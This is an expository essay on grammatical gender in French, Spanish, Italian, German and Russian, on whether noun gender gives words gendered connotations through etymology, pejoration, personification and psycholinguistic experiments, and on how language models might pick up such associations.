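# Grammatical gender, the connotations of nouns, and bias in language models

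## Grammatical gender and what else is called gender

A noun's grammatical gender is the class it belongs to, which affects the forms of the words that go with it. The German word for bridge, *Brücke*, is feminine and takes the feminine article *die*, while the Spanish word, *puente*, is masculine and takes the masculine article *el*. Bridges have no sex, but many people think a noun's gender affects its connotations, so that a bridge seems slightly more womanly in German than in Spanish. They also think language models trained on German and Spanish text learn this difference.

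That belief is a chain of five claims. First, grammar shapes what speakers associate with a noun, so someone who grew up saying *die Brücke* thinks of bridges as elegant, while a Spanish speaker thinks of them as sturdy. Second, texts record the association, because German writers call bridges elegant more often. Third, a model trained on those texts learns the association. Fourth, the association appears in the model's output, so the model describes a bridge as more elegant in German than in Spanish. Fifth, this does harm. The harm is hard to picture for a bridge and much easier to picture for a word such as "guard" or "doctor", where the associations are about people.

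Any of the five links could fail while the others hold. For instance, writers might describe masculine and feminine nouns differently for reasons unrelated to how anyone thinks. Some researchers treat the first link, the neo-Whorfian hypothesis (named after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf), as settled. Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) start from it in *Beyond Content*, their study of image generators. Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, call the hypothesis contentious and point out that two attempts to replicate the famous experiment on bridges failed.

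### Agreement in five languages

The linguist Greville Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, defines gender by agreement. A language has gender only if words outside the noun, such as articles, adjectives, pronouns and some verbs, change form to match it. In Russian, for example, a magazine (*žurnal*) *ležal* ("lay") on the table, a book (*kniga*) *ležala*, and a letter (*pis'mo*) *ležalo*. The three sentences have the same number, case and structure, so only the class of the noun can explain the different verb forms. The noun's own ending does not determine its gender. *Djadja* (uncle) ends in *-a* like *kniga*, but it takes *ležal* and is therefore masculine. Separate words for the sexes are not evidence of gender either. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has different words for "boy" and "girl" but no gender, because nothing else in the sentence changes with them.

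French, Spanish and Italian have two genders, and German and Russian have three. The phrases below mean "the old bridge" or "the old tower", except the neuter ones, which mean "the old house" and "the old building". Russian has no articles, so its phrases have no word for "the".

| Language | Masculine | Feminine | Neuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | le vieux pont (bridge) | la vieille tour (tower) | none |
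| Spanish | el puente viejo (bridge) | la torre vieja (tower) | none |
| Italian | il ponte vecchio (bridge) | la torre vecchia (tower) | none |
| German | der alte Turm (tower) | die alte Brücke (bridge) | das alte Haus (house) |
| Russian | staryj most (bridge) | staraja bašnja (tower) | staroe zdanie (building) |

In German, the word for bridge is feminine and the word for tower is masculine, while the other four languages have the reverse. The languages also differ in where gender agreement appears. German articles, pronouns and adjectives before the noun agree, but an adjective after "is" has the same form for all three genders. Russian past-tense verbs agree in gender, as in *ležal* and *ležala*, but German verbs never do. German and Russian lose the gender distinction in the plural, while Spanish and Italian keep it.

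English is a borderline case, which matters because experimenters often use it as the language without gender. Corbett counts pronouns as agreement, so in his view "he", "she" and "it" give English a gender system, though a very unusual one. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019), a study of how software works out whom a pronoun refers to, follows the more common view that English has no grammatical gender.

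Why call the classes "masculine" and "feminine" at all? Kibort and Corbett, in *Gender*, explain the labels by a minority of the members. Linguists call a gender feminine if nouns for females belong to it. Other nouns may sit in the same class because they have a similar form, or for no discoverable reason, and the label then tells us nothing about them. (The word "gender" itself goes back to Latin *genus*, which meant "kind".)

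### How a noun gets its gender

Speakers can use a noun's meaning and its form to work out its gender. Corbett, in *Systems of Gender Assignment*, finds languages that use meaning alone and languages that use both, but none that use only form. Kannada, spoken in southern India, relies on meaning. Nouns for men are masculine, nouns for women are feminine, and nearly all others are neuter, apart from those for some gods, demons and heavenly bodies. In French, by contrast, the word for a table is feminine, which raises the question of whether grammar affects how speakers think of tables.

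In the five European languages, meaning determines the gender of most nouns for men and women, but not of other nouns. Corbett shows this in Russian by comparing words for similar things. The word for a chair (*stul*) is masculine, for a stool (*taburetka*) feminine, and for an armchair (*kreslo*) neuter. The word for eye is masculine, for cheek feminine, and for ear neuter. Russian even has both a masculine and a feminine word for a car, *avtomobil'* and *mašina*. The set of endings a noun takes does predict its gender. Nouns that end in a plain consonant are masculine, those in *-a* are mostly feminine, those in *-o* are neuter, and those with a final soft sign (a letter that marks a softened consonant) can be masculine or feminine. If the form and meaning of a noun for a person point to different genders, the noun follows its meaning, which is why *djadja* ("uncle") is masculine.

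German has more cues. Nouns with the suffixes *-ung*, *-heit* and *-keit* are feminine, those with *-chen* and *-lein* are neuter, and about nine in ten nouns that end in *-e* are feminine, including *Brücke* (bridge). *Sprung* (jump) is masculine, but its *-ung* is part of the stem, not a suffix. In Italian, *-o* usually goes with masculine and *-a* with feminine, while *-e* can be either, as in *il ponte* (the bridge) and *la notte* (the night).

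Other nouns get their gender from their history. *Puente*, *pont* and *ponte* are masculine because Latin *pons* was. The Greek word *problema* was neuter. It became masculine in French, Spanish and Italian, which have no neuter, stayed neuter in German (*das Problem*), and became feminine in Russian, where most nouns ending in *-a* are feminine. These three outcomes are unlikely to reflect anything about problems.

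A rule can predict a noun's gender perfectly and still have no bearing on women or men. German *Männlichkeit* and French *virilité* both mean manliness, and both are feminine because of their endings. Williams and colleagues quote the American linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who saw no practical way to determine the gender of a German or French noun, and cite many others who thought the gender of nouns for things arbitrary. Corbett reports that rules predict the gender of at least 85% of nouns in every language that linguists have studied carefully. Bloomfield was probably too pessimistic about prediction, but the two views concern different things, since gender that rules predict can still be arbitrary in meaning.

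### Grammar, word meaning, person and stereotype

Much confusion about bias comes from using the word "gender" for four different things. Hellinger and Bußmann, in *Gender across languages*, list them as grammatical, lexical, referential and social gender, and Cao and Daumé adopt the same division.

Lexical gender is a word's built-in reference to one sex, as in "mother" or "son". It doesn't require an actual person. In "Every son loves his parents" the speaker has no particular son in mind, but "his" is still the natural pronoun. Referential gender is the sex or gender of the person a speaker is talking about, as the speaker's words express it. Social gender covers the expectations a society attaches to women and men. The most relevant here are gender stereotypes, widespread beliefs that a trait, role or activity belongs to one or the other. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian"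 picture a woman, although neither noun specifies a sex and English has no grammatical gender to suggest one.

These four properties are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because they agree for a word like French *la mère* (the mother). Three other nouns show how they can differ.

The French noun *sentinelle* (guard) is feminine even when the guard is a man, so an attentive male guard is *une sentinelle attentive*, with a feminine adjective. The word's meaning doesn't specify a sex, and the person may be a man or a woman, but the stereotype is male. Nouns with one grammatical gender that can refer to people of any sex are fixed-gender person nouns. Other examples are French *une personne* and *une victime*, Spanish *la víctima* and German *der Mensch* (the human being). Saeed and colleagues use *sentinelle* as their lead example of a narrower type, the gender-divergent noun, whose grammatical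 gender is the opposite of the stereotype. *Une personne* is a fixed-gender noun but not a gender-divergent one, because it has no gender stereotype.

Most nouns for people are more flexible. German has pairs such as *Chef* and *Chefin* (a male and a female boss), though speakers also use the masculine form for mixed groups, a use called the masculine generic. Italian *insegnante* (teacher) has one form for both sexes, and the words around it can show which is meant. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translations, gives the example of *vecchio insegnante* for an old male teacher and *vecchia insegnante* for an old female one. The adjective's agreement shows the teacher's sex here, unlike agreement with *sentinelle*.

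*Das Mädchen* (the girl) has the opposite problem. It refers to a female person, but the suffix *-chen* makes it neuter. Corbett (2022), in *The Agreement Hierarchy revisited*, notes that the article and adjective stay neuter, while a later pronoun can be neuter *es* (it) or feminine *sie* (she). Across many languages, he finds that agreement with a noun's meaning rather than its form becomes more likely, or at least no less likely, from adjectives beside the noun to verbs and other predicates, then to relative pronouns, then to personal pronouns. English speakers do something similar with number when they say "this family", never "these family", but later refer to the family as "they".

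The Russian word *врач* (*vrač*, doctor) ends in a consonant and takes the endings of a masculine noun, but it can refer to a woman. "The doctor came" can be either *vrač prišël*, with a masculine verb, or *vrač prišla*, with a feminine one. As Corbett points out, the feminine verb makes clear that the doctor is a woman; with the masculine verb, the doctor could be a man or a woman. Speakers can combine a masculine adjective with a feminine verb but not a feminine adjective with a masculine verb, and feminine agreement is fully acceptable only when the noun is in the nominative, the case of the subject.

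Nouns like *vrač* let researchers vary the stereotype while keeping the grammar constant. *Gender stereotypes in agreement processing with role nouns* (2025) reports an experiment in which 62 Russian speakers read sentences one word at a time. All the professions had masculine form and no established feminine partner, but half were stereotypically female, such as *pediatr* (pediatrician), and half stereotypically male, such as *mjasnik* (butcher). Feminine agreement slowed readers overall. At the first word that showed feminine agreement, the delay was about 35 milliseconds larger for the male professions. Even "butcher" with a feminine verb slowed readers less than a truly ungrammatical sentence did, though that difference was statistically significant at only one word. So the form of the noun and the stereotype of the job affect the same reader separately. The experiment used just sixteen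 professions and took its stereotype labels from an earlier survey by Garnham and Yakovlev, in which 106 people, 87 of them women, estimated the share of women and men in each job.

*Die Brücke* is grammatically feminine, but the noun has no sex in its meaning, refers to no person and matches no stereotype about who does what. Any further womanliness must be a gendered connotation, a suggestion of womanliness or manliness that a noun carries beyond what it refers to. Rescigno and colleagues conclude that nouns for things are useless for measuring social bias, since things have no sex and the gender of their nouns is purely a matter of form. This is a good reason not to count *die* before *Brücke* as prejudice. It does not rule out the neo-Whorfian hypothesis, which is about the people who talk about bridges and can be tested only with evidence about them, even though bridges themselves are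 sexless.

### How a language model represents a noun

A language model is a program that computes how probable each word is in a given context. To train it on enormous quantities of text, its developers hide a word, let the program compute a probability for every candidate, and adjust its internal numbers slightly so that the word the writer used becomes more probable next time. After billions of adjustments, the numbers reflect which words tend to occur together. In correct German, *eine alte* often comes before *Brücke* and never before *Turm*, so agreement is one of the easier regularities to learn. Each word in the model has an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training derives from the words it occurs with. Older systems had one fixed list per word (a static embedding), whereas current models compute a new list from the surrounding sentence each time the word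 appears (a contextual embedding). *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) traces the grammatical gender in embeddings to the articles and adjectives that accompany each noun.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers: cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which count how often a Spanish noun occurs near *el*, near *la* and near *piedra* (stone). If *puente* (bridge) is (4, 0, 3), *hombre* (man) is (5, 0, 0) and *mujer* (woman) is (0, 5, 0),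 each has length 5. The similarity of *puente* and *hombre* is (4×5 + 0×0 + 3×0) / (5×5) = 0.8, and that of *puente* and *mujer* is 0. Xiao and Li score how far a noun leans towards one sex by subtracting its average similarity to words associated with women from its average similarity to words associated with men. In this example, *puente* scores 0.8 towards men only because it shares the article *el* with *hombre*.

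## How nouns come to sound masculine or feminine

Many people associate authority with men and associate care, gossip and beauty with women. The everyday nouns for these four concepts have the following genders in the five languages.

| | French | Spanish | Italian | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | l'autorité (f) | la autoridad (f) | l'autorità (f) | die Autorität (f) | avtoritet (m) |
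| Care | le soin (m) | el cuidado (m) | la cura (f) | die Pflege (f) | zabota (f) |
| Gossip | le commérage (m) | el chisme (m) | il pettegolezzo (m) | der Tratsch (m) | spletnja (f) |
| Beauty | la beauté (f) | la belleza (f) | la bellezza (f) | die Schönheit (f) | krasota (f) |

Grammar and stereotype agree in ten of the twenty cells, no better than a coin would do, and five of the ten come from beauty alone. Russian happens to match on all four words, while French and Spanish match only on beauty. Even the Russian score depends on the choice of word, since *vlast'*, which means authority in the sense of power, is feminine. (The mismatches are gender-divergent nouns, the type on which Saeed and colleagues built their test of image generators.)

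In *Across-language masculinity of oceans and femininity of guitars*, Dubenko (2022) looked up 529 common nouns in nine Indo-European languages. She found 45 that are feminine in all nine, including "beauty", and 13 that are masculine in all nine. Dubenko argues that many of these genders come from the nouns' meanings. The ocean, for example, is big and strong, and the kitchen is traditionally associated with women. But "bomb", "threat" and "energy" are also on the feminine list. Dubenko assigns rage and hostility to an "inferior" side of the archetypal woman, and responsibility and virtue to a "superior" side. With both sides available, it is hard to imagine a feminine noun that wouldn't fit. She also checked Hebrew, where "beauty" is masculine.

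Word endings can explain why the nouns for both beauty and authority are often feminine. *Liberty, Justice, and Victory* (Cervone, Scatolon and Cimmino Picone, 2025) found that abstract nouns tend to be feminine in seven of nine Indo-European languages. Many historical linguists trace the feminine gender itself to an old suffix that formed abstract and collective nouns and originally had nothing to do with women. The endings of *autorité*, *autoridad*, *autorità* and *Autorität* all come from the Latin suffix *-tas*, which formed feminine nouns regardless of their meaning. The paper also reports that people associate abstract ideas with women, so the feminine gender may have acquired some psychological meaning even though it began with suffixes.

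Gossip seems womanly even to many people whose word for it is masculine. A noun can get a gendered connotation from the word it derives from, from what happens to feminine titles, from art and stories that personify what it names, or from the people who do what it names. Grammatical gender plays a different role in each case.

### Descent from a word for a woman or a man

French *commérage* comes from *commère*, which originally meant a godmother. Saint-Pierre (2008), in *«Compagnon», «commère» & cie*, dates *commère* and its partner *compère* (godfather) to the twelfth century and derives them from the church Latin for "mother with" and "father with". *Commérage* followed in the mid-sixteenth century and first meant a baptism. According to Word Histories' *the curious history of the word ‘gossip’* (2017), *commère* came to mean a female friend, then a woman who likes talking about other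 people's private lives, and only this last sense survives. *Compère* came to mean a male friend, and its meaning developed no further.

French speakers can still hear *commère* in *commérage*. Larousse defines *commérage* as the talk of a *commère*. Le Robert's *Synonyms of commère* defines a *commère* neutrally, as a person who knows and spreads all the news, but most of the synonyms it lists are words for women, such as *bavarde* and *cancanière*. *Commérage* is still masculine, because French nouns with the suffix *-age* are masculine whatever word they come from.

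English speakers changed the meaning of "gossip" in much the same way, without the influence of grammatical gender. The word began as *godsibb*, a godparent of either sex, then came to mean a close friend, often a woman present at a birth, and later idle talk. The connotation here comes from the base word and from what people thought of the women it referred to, not from grammatical gender.

Italian *pettegolezzo* is a weaker example than it looks. Larousse lists it as masculine and translates it with two masculine French nouns, *commérage* and *ragot*. It comes from *pettegolo* (gossipy), which has a feminine form, *pettegola*, but is not itself a word for a woman. Etymologists usually trace *pettegolo* to Venetian and to *peto* (fart). German *Tratsch* imitates the sound of chatter, Russian *spletnja* comes from a verb for weaving, and the origin of Spanish *chisme* is uncertain. If German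 or Spanish speakers think of gossip as women's talk, the origin of their word for it can't be the reason.

A word's origin can also stop affecting its connotations. Latin *virtus*, from *vir* (man), meant manliness and courage. Its descendants *vertu*, *virtud* and *virtù* are feminine, as *virtus* was, but when French speakers came to talk of a woman's *vertu*, they usually meant her chastity. The connotation almost reversed while the gender stayed the same. Speakers can even attribute a false origin to a word. Germans joke that *herrlich* (splendid) comes from *Herr* (gentleman) and *dämlich* (stupid) from *Dame* (lady), but *dämlich* comes from a dialect verb for being dazed.

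The written record for *commère* and *commérage* is good, with dated forms and a clear sequence of senses. But the dates in etymological dictionaries are evidence about the sixteenth century, and dictionary definitions are only indirect evidence of whether someone who complains about *commérages* at the office today has women in mind.

### Feminine titles and their masculine partners

A French *maître* is a master, a teacher or a lawyer. A *maîtresse* can be a schoolteacher too, but the word also means a married man's lover. A *gouverneur* runs a province or a central bank, while a *gouvernante* usually looks after someone's children or house, although Margaret of Austria ruled the Netherlands with that title in the early sixteenth century. In Italian, *cortigiana* already meant a courtesan by 1528, so Baldassare Castiglione called the courtier's female counterpart *donna di palazzo*, the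 lady of the palace, in *Il Cortegiano*, his book on the ideal courtier. Spanish *zorro* is a fox or a crafty man, and *zorra* is a vixen or a prostitute. An *hombre público* is a man in public life, while *mujer pública* is an old term for a prostitute.

In Russian, the suffixes *-ša* and *-icha* turned a man's rank or trade into a word for his wife, so the *general'ša* in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* (1869) is a general's wife. When women took up these occupations, speakers used the same suffixes for them, often with a slighting tone, as in *vračicha* for a woman doctor. A woman who works as an office secretary is a *sekretarša*, but a woman who was secretary of a Communist Party committee was a *sekretar'*, the masculine form.

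Muriel Schulz gave the best-known account of this decline in "The Semantic Derogation of Woman" (1975). hellog's *女性を表わす語の意味の悪化 (1)* (2014), a Japanese blog entry on the history of English, quotes her thesis that virtually every neutral word for women has at some point acquired a debased or obscene sense. She had found about a thousand English words and phrases that describe women in sexually derogatory ways, and one slang dictionary alone had over 500 synonyms for "prostitute" but only 65 for "whoremonger". The blog adds pairs in which only the woman's word acquired a worse meaning, such as "spinster" beside "bachelor". *Sluts, Bitches, and Battle-axes*, a piece on insults to women, gives similar histories. "Wench" simply meant a girl in the thirteenth century, and "hussy" comes from *husewif*, a housewife. The piece also notes that the French *garce*, roughly "bitch", was once just the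 feminine of *gars* (lad).

Schulz's comparison of 500 terms for prostitutes with 65 for their customers doesn't measure how a language treats women and men in general, because the two groups are not equivalent. She also collected words whose meanings had worsened, which leaves open how many had not. She attributed the decline to men's prejudice against women, which, hellog reports, she traced to a sexual fear of them. That is speculation about motives, which word histories can't really test. Her evidence is most useful here because it is all English. Nouns in a language without grammatical gender went through the same decline, so grammatical gender can't be necessary for it.

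German linguists have debated the cause in more detail. *Frau* meant a noblewoman in Old High German and now means any woman, while *Weib*, once the neutral word, is now derogatory. Rudi Keller (1995) attributed this to politeness. He argued that courtly speakers chose a slightly too grand word over a slightly too plain one, so the grand word became ordinary and the ordinary word became rude. Damaris Nübling (2011) thinks the words took on worse meanings because society held women in low regard. She objected that politeness can make a word less prestigious but can't give it a contemptuous or sexual meaning. *Magd* (once a young woman) came to mean a maidservant, and *Dirne* (once a girl) came to mean a prostitute. Speakers were polite to men too, and *Herr* spread down the social scale much as *Frau* did, without becoming an insult.

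Sökefeld (2023) tested the two accounts in *Höflichkeit von Personenbezeichnungen in historischen Wörterbüchern und die Pejorisierung von Frauenbezeichnungen*. She annotated the entries for 30 German words for women and men, with 882 example sentences, in five dictionaries dating from 1556 to the 1790s. The last dictionary, by Johann Christoph Adelung, describes Keller's mechanism almost exactly: people put *Frau* before a humble woman's surname to show her respect. *Herr* had meanwhile become so common that people no longer used it before the names of emperors and kings.

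The example sentences point partly the other way. Sökefeld counted 33 negative descriptions of male referents and 15 of female ones, but 25 of the 33 come from entries for a single word, *Bube* (a boy or a rogue), so the totals are weak evidence against Nübling. Five sentences disparage women as a group, among them a proverb that women have long skirts and short sense, and none disparage men as a group, though five sentences prove little. Sökefeld sides with Keller on *Frau*, *Jungfrau* and *Herr*, but thinks contempt probably played a part as well. She did not analyse the sexual senses of words such as *Dirne*, where Nübling's case is strongest. She found that some words for men had worsened in meaning too, such as *Junker*, a young nobleman, which Adelung said people used of grown noblemen with some contempt.

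For the other languages, the documentation is mostly collected pairs. Marina Yaguello gathered French ones in *Les mots et les femmes* (1978). Alma Sabatini gathered Italian ones in *Il sessismo nella lingua italiana* (1987), where she also advised against the suffix *-essa* for women in the professions. Álvaro García Meseguer, who wrote on Spanish from the 1970s, called such pairs "apparent duals" because the two forms look like counterparts but aren't. He later argued that the fault lies with speakers and their culture, not with Spanish as a system. Luise Pusch's *Das Deutsche als Männersprache* (1984) is the classic German critique, and Hellinger and Bußmann's volumes have a chapter on each of the five languages.

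This is plenty of evidence that the pattern exists in languages that are only distantly related, but poor evidence of how common it is. An author looking for divergent pairs will list *maître* and *maîtresse* and pass over *acteur* and *actrice* or *Lehrer* and *Lehrerin*, whose meanings have stayed close. Without a random sample of pairs, nobody can say what share of feminine titles lost standing, or how that compares with the share of masculine titles that did.

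A feminine form gives speakers a separate word for a woman, and that word can develop its own meaning, as *gouvernante* did. How the meaning changes depends on what speakers think of women and what work women do. The noun doesn't have to be grammatically feminine, since the neuter *Weib* and the feminine *Dirne* both became insulting.

### Death, Sin and the days of the week

Grammatical gender is more plausibly a cause when people personify things. An artist who depicts Justice as a person has to choose a sex, and the noun's gender is an obvious guide. The linguist Roman Jakobson collected examples from Russian in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959). The painter Repin was baffled that German artists had depicted Sin as a woman, because sin is feminine in German (*die Sünde*) but masculine in Russian (*grech*). A Russian child was astonished that a book of German tales showed Death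 as an old man, because death is masculine in German (*der Tod*) but feminine in Russian (*smert'*). Russians also have a superstition that a dropped knife (*nož*, masculine) means a male guest is coming and a dropped fork (*vilka*, feminine) a female one.

Jakobson's most systematic example is a test at the Moscow Psychological Institute in 1915. Russians who personified the days of the week consistently made Monday, Tuesday and Thursday men and Wednesday, Friday and Saturday women, without realising that they were following the genders of the nouns. Jakobson does not say how many people took part or how the experimenters put the question. Days of the week also have few features that might suggest a man or a woman, so there was little besides the noun to influence the choice. He held that grammar matters little to thought when people use language to convey knowledge, but a great deal in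 jokes, dreams, magic and above all poetry.

Death is the figure with the longest record, and its gender only partly follows grammar. Guthke (1999), in *The Gender of Death*, finds that French, Spanish and Polish artists and writers usually make Death a woman and German ones usually make Death a man, as the grammar would suggest. But English speakers also think of the Grim Reaper as male, and so do Finns and Hungarians, whose languages have no grammatical gender. Spanish and German also have exceptions, such as the male reaper in *Don Quixote* and the female Death in folklore from the south-east of the German-speaking area.

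That German figure is called *die Tödin*, from *Tod* with the feminine suffix *-in*, so the people who told stories about her had already imagined Death as a woman and changed the noun to match. Rilke did something similar in the fifth of his *Duino Elegies*, which he wrote in German, when he gave a female Death the French name *Madame Lamort*. Guthke doubts that grammatical gender explains much, and looks instead to religion and cultural history, for example to whether people blamed Adam or Eve for bringing death into the world.

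Individual cases like these can support either side, so a count is useful. For *Grammar in art* (2011), Segel and Boroditsky searched ARTstor, a digital library of over a million images, for works from 1200 onwards with the keywords "personification" or "allegory". They kept works from Italy, France, Germany and Spain and dropped duplicates, unclear cases and neuter nouns, which left 765 personifications of 243 different things, such as love, justice, geometry and silence. A coder who did not know the nouns' genders judged whether each figure was male or female.

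The sex of the figure matched the gender of the noun in the artist's language in 78% of cases. Artists depicted 86% of the things with feminine nouns as women, but only 60% of those with masculine nouns as men. Because 72% of all the figures were women, a person who knew no grammar and guessed "woman" every time would have been right 72% of the time. A fairer baseline is about 58%, the match expected if the sex of the figures were unrelated to the gender of the nouns and the proportions of each stayed the same. The actual match is well above that, so there is a relationship, but it is weaker than the 78% suggests.

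The most persuasive of Segel and Boroditsky's checks was limited to things whose nouns differ in gender between the languages. The figure's sex still matched the noun's gender in 71% of these cases. A shared European tradition could produce matches without grammar by making Justice a woman everywhere, but it could not easily explain why the same thing is a man in one country and a woman in another. The match was 75% for the rarer allegories, where artists had fewer earlier works to copy. By language, it was 82% for Italian artists, 80% for French, 62% for German and 54% for Spanish, though there were only 24 Spanish cases.

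More than half of the sample is Italian, and the influence of artistic tradition is hard to rule out entirely. From 1593 artists could look up how to depict an abstract idea in Cesare Ripa's *Iconologia*, an Italian handbook that went through many editions and translations, so two painters who both depicted Fraud as a woman may have followed the same source. Segel and Boroditsky accept that their data can't establish whether language shaped the art, the art shaped the language, or both. They also discuss an exception, Alfred Kubin's drawing of Death as a woman, *The Best Physician*. Kubin was educated in German, in which the word for death is masculine, but he was born in Bohemia, where the Czech word is feminine, and his mother died when he was ten. It is unclear which of these influenced the drawing.

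Grammatical gender probably influences how people personify things, and this is the best-documented way it might affect a noun's connotations. It is much less certain that the effect extends to everyday speech. A German who imagines Death as a man with a scythe doesn't necessarily associate a death certificate with masculinity. Experiments that ask people to describe ordinary objects provide more direct evidence about everyday speech than paintings do.

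### Who does the thing

The word for "beard" is feminine in French, Spanish, Italian and Russian, but nobody thinks of beards as womanly. Dubenko's exceptions include the words for "skirt", which is masculine in German (*der Rock*), and "cradle", which is masculine in French (*le berceau*). People know that women usually wear skirts and have usually rocked cradles, and the masculine article makes no obvious difference to how they see either object.

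Authority has long been associated with men. In Rome, *auctoritas* belonged to senators and guardians, who were men, and a woman needed her guardian's *auctoritas* for many legal transactions. Yet the Latin noun is feminine, as is the French *autorité*. Jobs are easier to trace because the proportion of men and women doing them can change. Most doctors in tsarist Russia were men, and by 1950 about three quarters of Soviet doctors were women, but *vrač*, the Russian word for doctor, remained masculine.

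The gender associations of occupations are well documented, because researchers can compare employment figures with surveys of what people believe. Nobody keeps such figures for abstract nouns such as care or gossip, so the evidence has to come from what people write. Dictionaries are one source, because their compilers choose example sentences to show how people normally use a word. Sökefeld summarises several studies of German dictionaries, including Pusch's. They all found that the examples mostly show women as dependents of men and in connection with home, family and childbearing.

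Her own count suggests that beauty may have got its feminine connotation from the way people praised women. In the old dictionaries, women and men received almost the same number of compliments, 44 and 46, but 14 of the women's were about their looks, compared with four of the men's. This was the only statistically significant difference in her counts of praise and blame. The most common compliment for a woman was *schön* (beautiful). The noun *Schönheit* (beauty) is grammatically feminine because of its suffix, *-heit*, regardless of whom the compilers called beautiful.

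## Whether speakers give objects gendered traits

A German speaker must know that *Brücke* (bridge) is feminine to use the word correctly. According to the neo-Whorfian hypothesis, this also affects how she thinks of bridges. In the strong version of the hypothesis, gender changes the concept itself, so that her idea of a bridge includes something womanly. This should be true even when she looks at a bridge in silence, describes one in English, or hasn't heard anyone mention women or men. In the weak version, her idea of a bridge is much the same as anyone else's, but she uses the word's gender as a cue in some tasks, such as when a psychologist asks whether a bridge in a cartoon should have a man's voice or a woman's.

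If people use grammatical gender as a cue only when someone asks about an object's sex, it would leave little trace in the texts that language models learn from, because few writers discuss whether a bridge would have a man's or a woman's voice. An effect on the adjectives people choose would leave a larger trace.

Neither version claims that language determines thought. Boroditsky and Schmidt (2000), in *Sex, Syntax, and Semantics*, described that doctrine as long abandoned but suggested two ways grammar could still influence concepts. A Spanish child who has to learn that the sun is masculine (*el sol*) might remember it by thinking of the sun as powerful and threatening, while a German child who learns the feminine *die Sonne* might think of its warmth. Later, speakers have to mark the noun's gender repeatedly in articles and adjectives, which might draw their attention to the qualities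 of the sun that fit that gender.

### Asking for a voice

In the most common experiment, participants see an object and choose a man's or a woman's voice for it. Samuel, Cole and Eacott (2019), in *Grammatical gender and linguistic relativity*, reviewed 43 pieces of research with 5,895 participants and found this task in sixteen publications. Many of these publications report that the chosen voices broadly match the nouns' grammatical gender. In a study by Maria Sera and colleagues (1994), Spanish speakers chose voices that matched the gender of the Spanish nouns, as did children from about the second year of school. Adults who classified the pictures as masculine or feminine also tended to match the nouns' gender, and did so more strongly when the Spanish word appeared beside the picture.

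The question has no right answer, so a participant who doesn't want to choose at random needs a rule, and a Spanish speaker can use grammatical gender. She can give a chair the woman's voice because it is *la silla*, without thinking of chairs as womanly. Boroditsky and Schmidt made this objection themselves in 2000, and it applies equally to experiments in which people give objects a sex or a first name. Sera and colleagues left the words "masculine" and "feminine" out of the instructions, but that doesn't help much when participants still have to choose between a man's voice and a woman's.

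Samuel and colleagues concluded that support for the hypothesis depended strongly on the task, and that much of it came from results that could be explained equally well in other ways. A voice experiment can't distinguish the two versions of the hypothesis, because both predict the same choices.

People don't always rely on grammar when they could, though. In *Can Quirks of Grammar Affect the Way You Think?*, Phillips and Boroditsky (2003) had participants rate how similar pictures of objects were to pictures of men and women. Ratings were higher when the object's grammatical gender matched the person's gender. Elpers, Jensen and Holmes repeated the work in 2022 as a registered replication, fixing their plan before they collected any data. Flint and Ivanova (2024), in *Testing a Distributional Account of Grammatical Gender Effects on Semantic Gender Perception*, report that the effect did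 not reappear, even though the pictures of men and women made sex about as obvious as it could be. Elpers and colleagues did find an effect when participants learned an artificial language, but that result is much weaker because people who have just memorised invented classes have good reason to think the experiment is about those classes.

### Apples with first names

Boroditsky and Schmidt designed a memory test to avoid the strategy objection. They tested 25 Spanish speakers, 16 German speakers and 20 English speakers, all in English, on 24 nouns that have opposite genders in Spanish and German. "Apple", for example, is feminine in Spanish (*la manzana*) and masculine in German (*der Apfel*). A computer randomly paired the nouns with first names, so one participant might learn that the apple was named Patrick and another that it was named Patricia. Each pair appeared on screen for five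 seconds. After five minutes of an unrelated task, the participants saw the nouns again and pressed a key to show whether each had been given a man's or a woman's name.

The Spanish and German speakers were right 82% of the time when the name matched the noun's gender in their own language, and 74% of the time when it didn't. This is better evidence than a choice of voices because the question had a right answer and nobody had to translate the instructions. Spanish speakers also did better when an apple had a female name, and German speakers when it had a male one, so nothing about apples can explain the result.

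The effect is also small. About twelve of the 24 names would have matched for each participant, so eight percentage points is roughly one more correct name out of twelve. The English speakers showed a gap of the same size. They scored 86% on names that fitted how masculine or feminine other English speakers had rated the object, and 78% on names that clashed with those ratings. Ordinary associations therefore made as much difference as grammatical gender did. Also, six of the 24 "objects" were animals (a fox, a frog, a whale, a cat, a mouse and a snail), which have a sex.

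*Between Two Grammatical Gender Systems* (Osypenko, Brandt and Athanasopoulos, 2025) recounts other researchers' mixed results with the same method. Pavlidou and Alvanoudi found no effect with Greek speakers, though they could not copy the procedure exactly because the original description left out too much. Kaushanskaya and Smith tested native English speakers and found that those with a lot of exposure to Spanish were worse at remembering names that clashed with the Spanish gender, but those with little exposure were not.

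Osypenko and colleagues ran the test, again in English, on 94 people who had grown up with both Ukrainian and Russian and 38 people who spoke only English. They chose the objects more carefully than Boroditsky and Schmidt had, keeping only those that a separate group had rated as neither masculine nor feminine. Eighteen of the objects had the same gender in both languages, such as the candle, which is feminine in both. For these, the bilinguals were right 63% of the time when the name matched the gender and 40% when it clashed, while the English speakers scored 57% and 59%. Another twenty objects, such as the umbrella, had opposite genders in the two languages. For these, gender had no effect, not even the gender in the language a participant knew better.

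The 23-point gap looks much more impressive than the eight-point one, but the 40% is strange, because people who remembered nothing and chose between the two answers at random would score 50% on average. Forgetting alone wouldn't lower the average below that, but biased guessing could. Suppose people remember a share *r* of the names and guess the rest, choosing the sex that fits the grammar with probability *g*. Their accuracy is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*g* for matching names and *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*) for clashing ones, which add up to 1 + *r*. The bilinguals' scores add up to 1.03, so *r* is 0.03 and *g* is about 0.62, meaning they remembered almost nothing and followed the grammar in about 62% of their guesses. The same calculation for Boroditsky and Schmidt's figures gives an *r* of 0.56 and a *g* of 0.59.

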